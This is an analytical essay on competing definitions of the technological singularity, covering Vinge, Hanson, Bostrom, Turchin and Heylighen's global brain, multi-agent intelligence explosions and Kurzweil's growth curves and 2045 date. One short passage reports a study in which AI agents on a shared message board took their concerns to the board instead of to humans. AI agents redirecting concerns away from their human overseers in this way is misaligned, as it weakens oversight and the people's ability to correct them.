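In a *Wired* interview that Elon University's collection of predictions dates to January 1995, Vinge said that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". The economist Robin Hanson thought such talk was stopping intelligent people from thinking about the future, so he organised a debate. He invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did; Good was invited but did not contribute (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to each commenter, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome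 human limits through technology.

Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly and have sciences of mind that apply to minds very unlike their own. One person may be unable to follow a very complex system, but groups already understand and manage systems that none of their members could alone. Hanson expected the usual growth in uncertainty as possibilities multiply further into the future, but he saw no point beyond which prediction becomes impossible. The programmer Hal Finney added that even insects predict human beings well enough for their own purposes. A butterfly has no idea why anyone would collect butterflies, but it does better than chance by avoiding large animals.

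Vinge wrote that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a level-headed view like Hanson's more plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, and that the mind's advantage might lie in what we would call extraordinarily good intuition. His own intuition still favoured strong unknowability, but he defended a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable. He added that in a soft takeoff, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death for people.

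The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that calling the singularity's outcome unpredictable is a far stronger claim than saying we don't know it, because it means nobody could find out. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't tell which present actions would help. Bostrom thought several things were predictable. For example, a superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. More importantly, its makers could choose its values and it would have the power to make the world fit them, so someone who knew the values could predict roughly where the world would end up. Similarly, a beginner at chess can't guess a grandmaster's next move but can safely guess who will win.

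Bostrom's argument lets us predict some broad outcomes only if the makers give the machine the values they intend, and he recognised that a serious mistake could prevent this. He also recognised that knowing the machine's goal might still leave much unknown. Even if we knew that a superintelligence would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, we might be unable to work out what such a universe would look like, or to imagine living in it.

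Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, set a lower standard for prediction, under which a forecaster needs only grounds for considering some futures more probable than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. By this standard, people can already make some predictions about any superintelligence. It almost certainly won't send signals faster than light or copy unknown quantum states, and mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve certain computing problems efficiently. Nielsen was much less sure about social, political and economic institutions, which people forecast badly even now. Vinge had once suggested that any goal people could state and objectively measure success at might be attainable after the Singularity, but he agreed that Nielsen had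 found clear goals that were not.

After Vinge settled for "less understandable", Hanson turned to the timing. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the mailing list, points out that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to imagine. Vinge's radical claim is that the same change will probably take only a few years. Hanson takes the argument from faster simulation to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and he finds that economic history does not support this. Growth accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, while brains ran at the same speed. Over the last century, computers became vastly faster, but growth hardly changed. Finney replied that computers might still have been doing too small a share of the world's thinking to affect the total. If so, the record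 of faster computers can't support Vinge's claim either.

### Superhuman minds without surprises, and surprises without them

Bostrom also asked whether the word "singularity" would still apply if superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast, but people could still predict what happens. In 1998 Vinge reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Neither point mentions a runaway, and he calls extreme speed "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. If the second point is a prediction about what superhuman minds would bring, rather than part of the definition, Bostrom's case would be a singularity about which Vinge had been partly wrong. But in his answer to the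 writer Damien Broderick, Vinge also calls the "prediction horizon" part of what he wanted to convey with the word, so the question remains open.

The philosopher Max More expected superhuman minds to cause a surge of progress but no singularity, because even a superintelligence would have to raise money, wait for the results of experiments and work with slower people and organisations. In that case, economists could keep using their models with some of the numbers changed. Vinge replied that he expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one.

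Prediction can also fail without superhuman minds. Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, gave the example of isolated hunter-gatherers who meet an industrial society. Their ideas of what can happen become useless almost at once, although the newcomers have the same kind of brain. The crisis that von Neumann foresaw in 1955 is a similar case. In the 2001 interview in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge grants that von Neumann's idea of unknowable progress resembles his own, but he traces the Singularity to superhuman intelligence. A collapse of prediction would therefore count as Vinge's Singularity only if superhuman intelligence had caused it.

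### The prediction horizon as a threshold

The prediction horizon is the point beyond which present models of the future no longer work. Alexander Chislenko, who also took part in 1998, preferred the term "concept horizon", because a horizon implies an observer and moves when the observer does. He thought most people had already reached theirs, since they had no useful model of how technology and society were changing. An engineer who follows a technology closely can see further ahead in it than someone who ignores it, so there is no single date at which everyone's models fail.

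A horizon can also recede. Suppose a forecaster's models hold until technology is ten times as powerful as on the day she makes her forecast. The table shows where her horizon lies if technology follows the exponential curve used earlier, e^(0.1t), and if it follows the hyperbola, 10/(10 − t).

| Year of forecast | Horizon, exponential growth | Horizon, hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | year 23.0 | year 9 |
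| 5 | year 28.0 | year 9.5 |
| 9 | year 32.0 | year 9.9 |
| 9.9 | year 32.9 | year 9.99 |

The horizon is always 23 years away with exponential growth. With hyperbolic growth, the distance shrinks from nine years to about five weeks, but the horizon's date still gets later with each new forecast she makes, and she never reaches it before year 10. The columns differ only because of the growth curve, so the existence of a horizon doesn't show that it is getting nearer.

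Vinge tied the limit of prediction to an event, the creation of superhuman minds, so a new forecast does not push it back as it would a forecaster's horizon. He compared the Singularity to the shock wave in front of a fast-moving body, which "moves closer as we accelerate through the critical speed". On the mailing list, he accepted that a person who became superhuman would more properly see a horizon, with further change always ahead. He kept the word "singularity" partly because he doubted that this would still be the same person. An embryo grows into a child, he wrote, but it would be odd to describe the child as an embryo that had passed a horizon.

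People can cross a prediction horizon without noticing, as everyone alive today has done with the horizon of a forecaster in 1900. People who acquire new technology also acquire new models of the world, so the present usually makes sense to them. Even the arrival of superhuman intelligence might go unnoticed. In his answer to Nielsen, Vinge allowed that people might mistake it for another force of nature.

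One way to turn the horizon into a proper threshold, based on Nielsen's standard, is to ask a particular forecaster for probabilities on a fixed list of questions about next year, the year after and so on, and score the answers as the dates pass. Her horizon is the distance at which she no longer does better than a person who rates every answer as equally likely. It would differ from other forecasters' horizons. It would also depend on the questions, because a prediction that nothing will travel faster than light should hold for much longer than one about share prices. The test is also slow, since it takes ten years to find out whether she can predict ten years ahead.

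## Turchin and Heylighen: the cybernetic definition

One of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence was a computer network that, together with its users, becomes a single intelligent entity. Valentin Turchin, a Soviet computer scientist, had earlier published a theory of how separate minds could combine into a larger one, and Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Free University of Brussels, later applied it to the internet. In their theory, the important change is the appearance of a new level of control over many previously separate systems, which can happen without any single machine becoming more intelligent than a person.

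Turchin and Heylighen both worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off, which changes the next measurement. The human body also uses feedback to stay near 37°C, and a cyberneticist can describe both systems in the same terms.

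### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) argued that people of ordinary intelligence could start at once on building a machine to solve problems that are beyond them. He treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from all the possible ones, and set aside the question of what intelligence really is. Producing possible answers is easy. He calculated that any given 13-symbol equation appears more than a hundred thousand times a second in a cubic centimetre of air, if one reads the molecules' turns to left and right as binary digits. A child who learns mathematics gets better at selecting, and writes down fewer formulas than before because she stops writing the wrong ones.

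Ashby measured selection in bits. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and each doubling of the options adds another. A man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, makes a one-bit selection when he asks his secretary to ring Green. She then makes a 15.6-bit selection by finding Green's number among 50,000 in the directory. His small selection leads to a larger one, just as a stoker shovelling coal releases far more energy than his muscles supply. A workman whose muscles provide a tenth of a horsepower may control a thousand horsepower, and Ashby remarked that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

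Ashby's working example was the Homeostat, four boxes of components that acted on one another and moved four needles. Whenever the needles did not stay at the centre, the machine changed its internal settings, trying one after another from a random collection of about 300,000 until the needles were stable again. Ashby had specified the goal without knowing which settings would achieve it.

Ashby defines a selection amplifier as something that selects over a greater range than its designer did. Both the Homeostat and the secretary fit this definition, which suggests that bits of selection are a poor measure of intelligence. If the directory were twice as long, the secretary would make a 16.6-bit selection with hardly any more thought.

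Ashby also recognised that a search might take too long to be useful. If a problem has a thousand parts with a hundred options each, a machine that tries one combination a second needs about 10¹⁹⁹² years to try them all. Trying a million every microsecond reduces this only to about 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years. But if the machine can settle each part separately, it needs at most 100,000 trials, which take little more than a day at one a second. Some problems, then, remain impractical even with an enormous increase in speed, but become easy if they can be divided into parts.

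### Turchin's ladder of control

In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin (1977) described evolution as a series of steps in which each controller comes under the control of a new one. He called such a step a metasystem transition. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, which Turchin wrote with the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn, formally defines it as the creation of a new system, S′, that contains some number of copies of a system S, possibly with variations, and a mechanism controlling their behaviour and production. Examples include single cells combining into many-celled organisms and conscripts forming an army.

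Each transition brings a new type of activity, which consists of controlling whatever the top level did before. Turchin and Joslyn list six steps between the first moving cells and human culture.

| What comes under control | New activity | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Movement | Organs such as flagella set parts of the cell in motion |
| Movement | Irritability, or simple reflex | An outside stimulus sets off the movement |
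| Irritability | Complex reflex | A nerve net makes the response depend on the animal's goal as well as the stimulus |
| Reflex | Associating | The animal learns, as when a dog salivates at a whistle that has accompanied food |
| Associating | Human thinking | People can direct the forming of associations themselves |
| Human thinking | Culture | Shared language, norms and knowledge shape what people think |

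The step from reflex to associating shows the idea most clearly. An animal with only inborn reflexes reacts the same way all its life, even when the results are bad. Once part of its nervous system can change the reflexes, the animal can learn from experience. The step to human thinking is less well established, and Turchin called it a hypothesis because so little was known about the thinking brain.

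Turchin believed that culture had since produced critical thinking and then science, the "super-brain" of humanity as a whole. In the book's last chapter, he had no doubt that people's nervous systems would one day exchange information directly, and he thought the joined network would have to come with a higher system of control. People might experience that system as something alien above them, or they might merge into a single consciousness, which he considered both more probable and more attractive. This integration is the closest thing in the book to a technological singularity. He allowed that it might never happen, since ants form stable societies without producing a new kind of thought, and humans might also prove unsuitable for integration.

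Turchin, who later lost his post for defending the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, knew that a theory of control over people could appeal to dictators. He argued that integration need not suppress the individual. Cells in a body continue to live and divide, and he thought free creative acts were the human equivalent. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because in an earlier chapter, *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, he writes that systems joined in this way specialise and lose their capacity for other activities, as muscle and nerve cells have done.

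### The global brain

In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen defines the global brain as the network of the planet's people and their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. It would make decisions, solve problems and discover new ideas, with no person, organisation or machine in charge.

In 1996 Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen designed algorithms for a web that learns. If many readers go from page A to page B and then to page C, the web strengthens this route and eventually creates a direct link from A to C, much as connections between brain cells grow stronger with use. Readers improve the web for one another without meeting or agreeing on anything. Wikipedia's editors also coordinate through their work, since each edit gives the next person something to correct or extend. Even so, Heylighen considered Wikipedia far from an active, autonomous global brain.

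Some writers expected the new level to emerge once the network was big enough. Peter Russell, who coined "global brain", and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress pointed out that the world would soon have ten billion people, about as many as the neurons then thought to be in a brain. Heylighen rejects this as a coarse analogy. Estimates of the number of neurons have since risen to about 100 billion, and even a match in numbers wouldn't explain why the parts would start to act together.

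Heylighen sees a bigger obstacle in free riders, who profit from others' efforts without contributing. Evolution has only rarely combined organisms into larger ones, because the larger organism needs a way to stop its parts from exploiting each other. People are both selfish and cooperative, and he concludes that humanity is not yet a superorganism, a living system whose parts are themselves organisms.

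Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, examined how far Turchin's concept applies to societies. Heylighen summarises their solution to the free-rider problem as shared culture. A free rider is usually outnumbered by everyone else in the group and comes under strong pressure to conform. Groups whose rules promote cooperation also outcompete groups whose rules don't. This may explain cooperation within tribes and nations, but a single global society would have no rivals to outcompete. A similar theory by the Australian evolutionist John Stewart has the same gap. In his example, a warlord learns to look after his community because a rival might otherwise oust him.

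Heylighen's other argument, which does not require rivals, is that people benefit from contributing to the web. They keep the knowledge they share and may gain a reputation or useful corrections. This is plausible for encyclopedias and open-source software, but these incentives do not stop people who profit from filling the web with spam or lies.

### Against a lone AI and endless growth

In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), his reply to Chalmers, Heylighen argues that intelligence could not arise in a closed system because it depends on a rich exchange with the outside world through the senses and action. He concludes that superhuman intelligence could emerge only from a distributed, self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies.

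The conclusion is stronger than the premise supports. The premise counts against a program sealed off from the world, but a single AI could have its own cameras, laboratories and robots. Language models also acquired many of their abilities from text, without bodies. Heylighen could reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so the abilities originally came from the network. That fairly explains their origin, but it doesn't show that later systems must keep depending on people.

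A metasystem transition doesn't require anything to become infinite, whereas Heinz von Foerster, another cyberneticist, published an equation in which the world's population becomes infinite on a particular date. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) models society as a living system that produces its own parts, both people and tools. Like any organism, it has to take in matter and energy and get rid of waste and heat, so its surroundings limit its growth however well organised it becomes.

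Turchin relied on exponential trends when he wrote about science, but he expected them to end. The number of scientists was doubling every ten years in the United States and every seven in the Soviet Union. In the most developed countries, up to 1 per cent of people worked in science, and he had read forecasts that a share above 25 per cent was improbable. In a constant population, doubling every ten years would take the share from 1 to 25 per cent in 46 years and to 100 per cent in 66. A new level of control could appear before or after this growth stopped.

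### What would show that the transition has happened

In cybernetics, one can test for control by disturbing the lower level and seeing whether anything corrects the disturbance. If a ship cuts a cable on the seabed, the internet's routers send the data another way, so the internet includes a level of control over traffic between computers. That transition happened decades ago, but it brought only machines under control. For people to be the controlled parts, the network would have to regulate what they think or do. Recommendation systems come closer, because they choose what to show each user based on what that user has clicked on. But each of them serves the aims of one company, and none regulates the thinking of humanity as a whole.

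The two halves of the theory are also in tension, because Turchin's definition requires a controlling mechanism and Heylighen's global brain has nobody in charge. They are compatible only if control can be spread over the whole system. Turchin and Joslyn allow this, since the earliest many-celled organisms had no separate controlling part and merely held their cells together. Heylighen likewise treats the market as a distributed control system. But merchants on different continents were coordinating through prices long before there were computers. The global transition is therefore centuries old if control without a controller counts, and Heylighen's global brain is not a metasystem transition if it doesn't.

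Turchin and Joslyn also claim that their concept provides "a kind of objective quantitative measure of evolution". The measure would be the number of levels of control. They find one level in a mechanical calculator, two in a computer with a stored program, and three once programmers write in Fortran, an early programming language that a translator turns into machine instructions. Yet Fortran saved programmers work without enabling the computer to calculate anything it couldn't before. The count also depends on how one describes the system. Turchin's ladder leaves out the joining of cells into many-celled organisms, because he thought it changed their structure but not their type of activity. He and Joslyn later made it their classic example.

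Dating a transition is difficult even if everyone agrees on the levels. Turchin proposed a "law of branching growth of the penultimate level", by which a rudimentary controller forms while there are still few systems to control. These systems then multiply because the controller has made large numbers of them useful. One observer could date the transition to the first rudiment and another to the multiplication, perhaps millions of years later. An observer who sees only the rudiment can't tell whether it will lead to anything. The historian Loren Graham, who wrote the foreword to Turchin's book, expected critics to ask whether readers could get a clear understanding of the term.

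Biologists have a stricter criterion for comparable events. *The first major transition* (2026), a paper on the origin of life, explains that when independent organisms combine into a new kind of individual, natural selection comes to act mostly on the group and is largely suppressed among its parts. An animal's body meets this criterion because its cells mostly survive or die together. Humanity does not, because people live and reproduce separately and there is no population of rival humanities for selection to act on.

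The Russian researchers Leonid and Anton Grinin do give dates, but their "cybernetic revolution" is the third great change in how people produce things, after the agrarian and industrial revolutions. They say it began in the 1950s and expect its final phase, starting around the 2030s, to spread self-regulating systems that need little human intervention. A self-driving car would be an example even if it weren't connected to other cars, whereas Turchin's transition requires many systems to come under common control.

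### Explosions made of many minds

Several 2026 works describe an intelligence explosion, or a route to superintelligence, that involves large numbers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the next explosion will come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, rather than from a single mind improving itself. In their view, earlier intelligence explosions happened when minds combined in new ways. Primates lived in larger groups, language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy coordinated people over long periods. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. This history resembles Turchin's ladder, although they base it on biologists'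 work on major transitions.

Their experimental evidence comes from within single models. They report that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, solve hard problems by simulating a debate between different points of view. When they strengthened this kind of conversation, they found that it accounted for the models' greater accuracy. Other models became more conversational when training rewarded them only for correct answers. These results are good evidence that debate helps reasoning, but a single machine of the kind Good imagined could hold the whole debate by itself.

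Evans and colleagues write that "the intelligence explosion is already here", pointing to people directing teams of agents and to agents that copy themselves. They don't state a condition that the world meets now but didn't before. They also doubt that "human scale" has a clear meaning, because human intelligence is already collective, so they can't use surpassing human intelligence as the condition.

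The formal definition of a metasystem transition demands little, and even agents that copy themselves can meet it. An agent with a complex task can make copies, give each a part of the work and combine the results. It then controls both the behaviour and the production of the copies, as the definition requires, but this new level of control disappears when the task is finished. To pick out a historic event, the definition would also have to require that the new level last and cover much of society, and specify for how long and how much.

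An account that treats intelligence as distributed can also use an ordinary performance threshold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that superintelligence might be a property of many coordinated agents, none of them superintelligent alone, just as a research institute can solve problems too broad for any one scholar. Dividing the work would help the agents overcome the limits of a single system, such as how much text it can handle at once. If the group also designed better agents, this would be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, with a group replacing the single machine.

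*Cognition spaces* (2026) raises the more distant possibility that a person and an AI could together become a new unit of selection. By the biologists' criterion, the pairs would have to succeed or fail as pairs, but at present a person can switch models whenever a better one appears.

The most concrete candidate for a new level so far consists only of AI agents. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) discusses a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents shared a message board. Some of them took their concerns to the board instead of to humans and treated it as a "reasonable authority". The paper argues that the agents, by using the board, created a higher-level social entity that then acted on them as an outside authority. It warns against reading moral feelings into their behaviour.

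Agents can consult a message board without being controlled by it. To test for control, researchers could change the messages and see whether the agents change their behavior, or add an agent that ignores the messages and see whether the others make it comply. As *The Hermon Moment* points out, technical records show the interactions of AI agents in far more detail than is available for any human society, so the cybernetic test for control would be easier to carry out on these agents than on the global brain.

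## Kurzweil: exponential progress and merger with machines

Turchin thought people might one day join into a single thinking system, but he gave no date. Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, and he estimates the date from growth curves.

### The merger and its dates

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by text conversation, by the end of the 2020s. Microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels would then link people to machines. The biological part of human intelligence would stay the same, while the machine part would at least double in power every year and eventually predominate.

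Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, defines the singularity as the point when technical progress becomes too fast for people without enhancements to follow, which he expects in 2045. He predicts that the machine intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the Singularity, but now defines the Singularity as the merger of humans with machines. He predicts that people will connect their brains to "virtual neurons in the cloud" and extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". This multiple compares an enhanced mind with the same mind unaided, whereas his earlier figure of a billion compared the machine intelligence created in one year with that of all humanity. If machines became superintelligent and people stayed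 as they are, that could be a Singularity by the 2005 definition but not by the 2024 one.

The start of the period is also unclear. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, and in 2005 he wrote that the Singularity would begin with the fifth, the merger of technology and human intelligence. In 2024 he wrote that passing the Turing test would bring us to the fifth epoch. Together, these statements imply that the Singularity starts in 2029, sixteen years before 2045, the date he gives for it. Perhaps 2045 is best read as the date by which the change will be unmistakable.

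### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that evolution, including that of technology, speeds up exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design the next generation. In his entry for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he points out that each new generation of chips has twice as many components and that each component is faster. Computing also attracts more investment as it gets cheaper, which raises the growth rate too. In the 1940s the computer industry was a handful of projects, and by 2005 its revenue exceeded a trillion dollars a year. Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

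Kurzweil accepts that the growth of any one technology eventually levels off, in an S-shaped curve. Computing has kept growing because relays replaced electromechanical machines, followed by vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next. His law of accelerating returns therefore holds only if a new technology takes over each time, and four past transitions are modest evidence that one always will.

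Kurzweil's best data are on the price of computing. On a logarithmic scale, his chart for 1939 to 2023 is roughly a straight line. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing at the time of his 2024 book as in 2005, and 1.6 trillion times as much as in 1959. These figures imply that the computing a dollar could buy doubled about every 20 months between 1959 and 2005 and about every 16 months from then until 2023. Growth sped up a little, as the law requires, but in 2005 Kurzweil had already put the doubling time at about a year.

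The human genome is one of his examples of how people misjudge such trends. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and sceptics thought the rest would take a century or more. If the amount transcribed doubles every year, the whole job takes less than fourteen years, which is within the official goal of fifteen.

Kurzweil also claims, much more broadly, that the rate of "paradigm shift", or fundamental technical innovation, doubles every decade. This rate cannot be read from price data, and his evidence for it is a set of historical milestones.

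### Why an exponential has no threshold

Suppose a quantity follows x(t) = Ae^(kt), where A is its starting value and k its growth rate. Then s years later it is

x(t + s) = Ae^(k(t + s)) = e^(ks) × x(t).

Moving s years along the exponential curve multiplies every value by the same number, e^(ks), which is equivalent to relabelling the vertical axis. The curve therefore looks the same from every point, with a flat past and a steep future, so its shape alone can't single out a date.

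Kurzweil writes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, it rises by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, every century, so a forecaster in 1900 could have said the same of the twentieth century compared with the nineteenth.

The "knee" of the curve moves with the edge of the chart. Suppose a square chart covers W years and is just tall enough to fit the curve's final value. The curve's slope then reaches 45 degrees at W − ln(kW)/k years from the left edge. For a quantity that doubles every decade, this formula gives the following dates.

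| Years on the chart | Curve reaches 45 degrees |
|---|---|
| 1900–2000 | 1972 |
| 1900–2050 | 2016 |
| 1900–2100 | 2062 |

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the knee of its exponential curve. In 2024 he wrote that "we entered the sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s. Anyone who plots an exponential from the distant past to a few decades ahead will find the knee near the present.

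In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) holds that exponential trends already existed a thousand years ago, and he later explained that they were too flat for anyone to notice. They look flat only when plotted on a scale that includes today's values. Kurzweil also says that the rate of progress is doubling every decade "right now". That doubling time can't have held that far back, because it would make all the progress before 1900, including farming, writing and the steam engine, equal to about five days of progress at the pace of 2000. His wording allows for slower doubling in the past, but then the curve is no longer a plain exponential.

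Under double exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the growth rate differs from one date to another. But the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so no particular rate marks a threshold at which the Singularity begins.

### Where 2045 comes from

Since the curve doesn't supply the date, something else must. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation in the 2005 book:

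1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing. One year's new computers will therefore perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly matching all human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. At the same spending, one year's new computers will perform 10³⁵, a billion times as many as all human brains.

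Kurzweil does not place the Singularity in the early 2030s, because he thinks intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly enough. His date of 2045 therefore depends on a ratio he chose. AI Impacts objects that nothing ties any event to a ratio of a billion, and that it is unclear why adding the equivalent of all human intelligence every year would not already be disruptive. The objection is a good one, because a billion is an arbitrary threshold. A ratio of one would at least mark the point where machines overtake people.

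The ratio gives Kurzweil a proper threshold, with a quantity, a condition and a way to check it. But it measures computation, and he agrees that computing power is not enough for intelligence without the right software.

The calculation also requires very fast growth. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, so computing per dollar would have to double about every five months to do it between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. At the recent pace of one doubling every 16 months, it would take forty years, which moves the date to the early 2070s. The choice of ratio also matters more at the slower pace, since using a million instead of a billion brings the Singularity forward by about four years if the doubling time is five months, but by thirteen years if it is 16 months.

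Kurzweil's other condition is that people without enhancements can no longer keep up. It would be less arbitrary if he had explained how to measure it. In a dialogue in the 2005 book, the character Molly asks how she will know that the Singularity is coming, and he tells her to wait until she has a million emails in her inbox. The condition also depends on the observer, as Vinge's prediction horizon does, because people who enhanced themselves fast enough could always keep up.

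### Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec on the mathematics

In 2001 Kurzweil discussed equations for the growth of computer speed and knowledge with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. They started from a loop in which computers help to produce knowledge, and people use the knowledge to build faster computers. Kurzweil assumed that computer speed rises in proportion to knowledge. This gives exponential growth, or double exponential growth if the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially. Moravec considered the case where speed rises exponentially with knowledge. Speed then follows the hyperbola 1/(T − t), and both speed and knowledge become infinite at the date T.

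Kurzweil preferred the double exponential because he did not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. This is a sound reason to reject literal infinity, but it doesn't determine which curve growth will follow before it reaches a limit. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a hyperbola could fit growth across a huge range of capabilities and fail only near the end. A finite world can't sustain a double exponential forever either. Kurzweil expects growth to change once intelligence has "saturated" the matter and energy nearby and can expand only by spreading through space.

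Critics can easily mistake Kurzweil's exponential curve for a hyperbola. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Michael Bess calculates that after about 27 years of acceleration, a twentieth century's worth of technological change would take roughly eight hours, which he calls a "palpable absurdity". His figures fit a series in which each period is half as long as the last. Kurzweil invites this reading when he writes that the world will make twenty years' worth of progress in fourteen years and then the same again in seven. If the periods kept halving, infinitely many of them would fit into 28 years, and progress would become infinite in a finite time, as it would on a hyperbola.

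If the rate of progress only doubles every decade, the periods shrink more slowly, to about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The fifteenth period lasts eleven months and ends after 44 years. By this measure, progress in 2045 would be about 23 times as fast as in 2000, an enormous change but hardly the "nearly vertical" growth that Kurzweil describes. He gets his much larger multiple, a billion, from the price of computing.

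### Were the milestones chosen to fit?

Kurzweil's evidence for a general acceleration is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots how long ago each of a series of major events happened against the time until the next one. With both axes logarithmic, the points lie close to a straight line. Life took two billion years to produce complex cells, while fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web.

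Critics, including the biologist PZ Myers, have objected that the choice of milestones produces the acceleration. If someone picks one event each from a billion years ago, a hundred million years ago, ten million years ago and so on, each gap is 90 per cent of the time from the earlier event to the present. Plotting the gaps against time before the present then gives a straight line, whatever the events are. People who know the recent past in more detail than the distant past will tend to write lists like this. A scholar in 1500 could have made such a list and found history accelerating towards 1500.

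Kurzweil replies that the line does not depend on his own selection. He plots fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they show the same trend. The trend also remains in the physicist Theodore Modis's grouping of the events into 28 clusters, which removes much of the disagreement over dates.

This answers the charge that Kurzweil picked convenient events himself, but not the charge that everyone who compiles such a list favours the recent past. Averaging removes random differences between lists but leaves a shared bias in place. The fifteen lists also aren't all independent, since two are Modis's own and his clusters draw on thirteen. A better test would use lists written centuries ago. If those also show history speeding up towards the year of writing, the acceleration comes from the compilers'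 point of view.

The straight line on these axes also means that the gap between events is proportional to the time left before the present, so events become infinitely frequent at the date of the chart, about 2005. This is hyperbolic growth, the kind Kurzweil rejected in his exchange with Moravec. If the pace of events had grown exponentially, the points would follow a curve.

Modis disagrees with Kurzweil about the future. He argues that real growth follows an S-curve, and that a quantity now at its "knee" may grow only another hundredfold.

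### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

Kurzweil first predicted in 1999 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers much harder than the usual ones. For years this prediction looked very optimistic. Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machines in about 2060. By May 2022, the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus matched his date, and it later moved to as early as 2026, three years before his.

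As of late 2026, the forecast has three years left and looks quite plausible. AI systems already do expert work in mathematics and programming, but the test measures whether a judge can tell a machine from a person. Kurzweil points out that a judge would easily identify a program that instantly solved every mathematical problem, so a machine has to hide many of its strengths to pass. Systems could therefore be far ahead of people in most fields and still fail a long interview with a suspicious judge.

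Kurzweil's account of how machines would reach human-level intelligence has held up less well than his predicted date of 2029. In 2005 he expected scientists to have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and to use what they learned to build human-level AI. They have no such models. Engineers instead trained large artificial neural networks, which resemble the brain only loosely, on enormous amounts of data. In his 2024 book he credits the progress largely to cheap computing, which made networks with many layers practical. That supports his emphasis on hardware. But even if AI reaches human level by 2029, that would do little to confirm his prediction of a Singularity in 2045, which also requires much faster growth in computing and a working connection between brains and machines.

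## Von Foerster and the economists: runaway population and output

Kurzweil measures progress partly by the price of computing and partly by lists of milestones that someone has to choose. Other writers look for a singularity in quantities that governments already track, mainly population and economic output. Neither measures intelligence, but both have long records, so anyone can check whether a predicted runaway happened.

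### The equation of 1960

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a short paper on population in the journal *Science*. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their number levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people might be different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size. They wrote this as

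dN/dt = a₀N^(1/k) × N, which has the solution N = K/(t₀ − t)^k.

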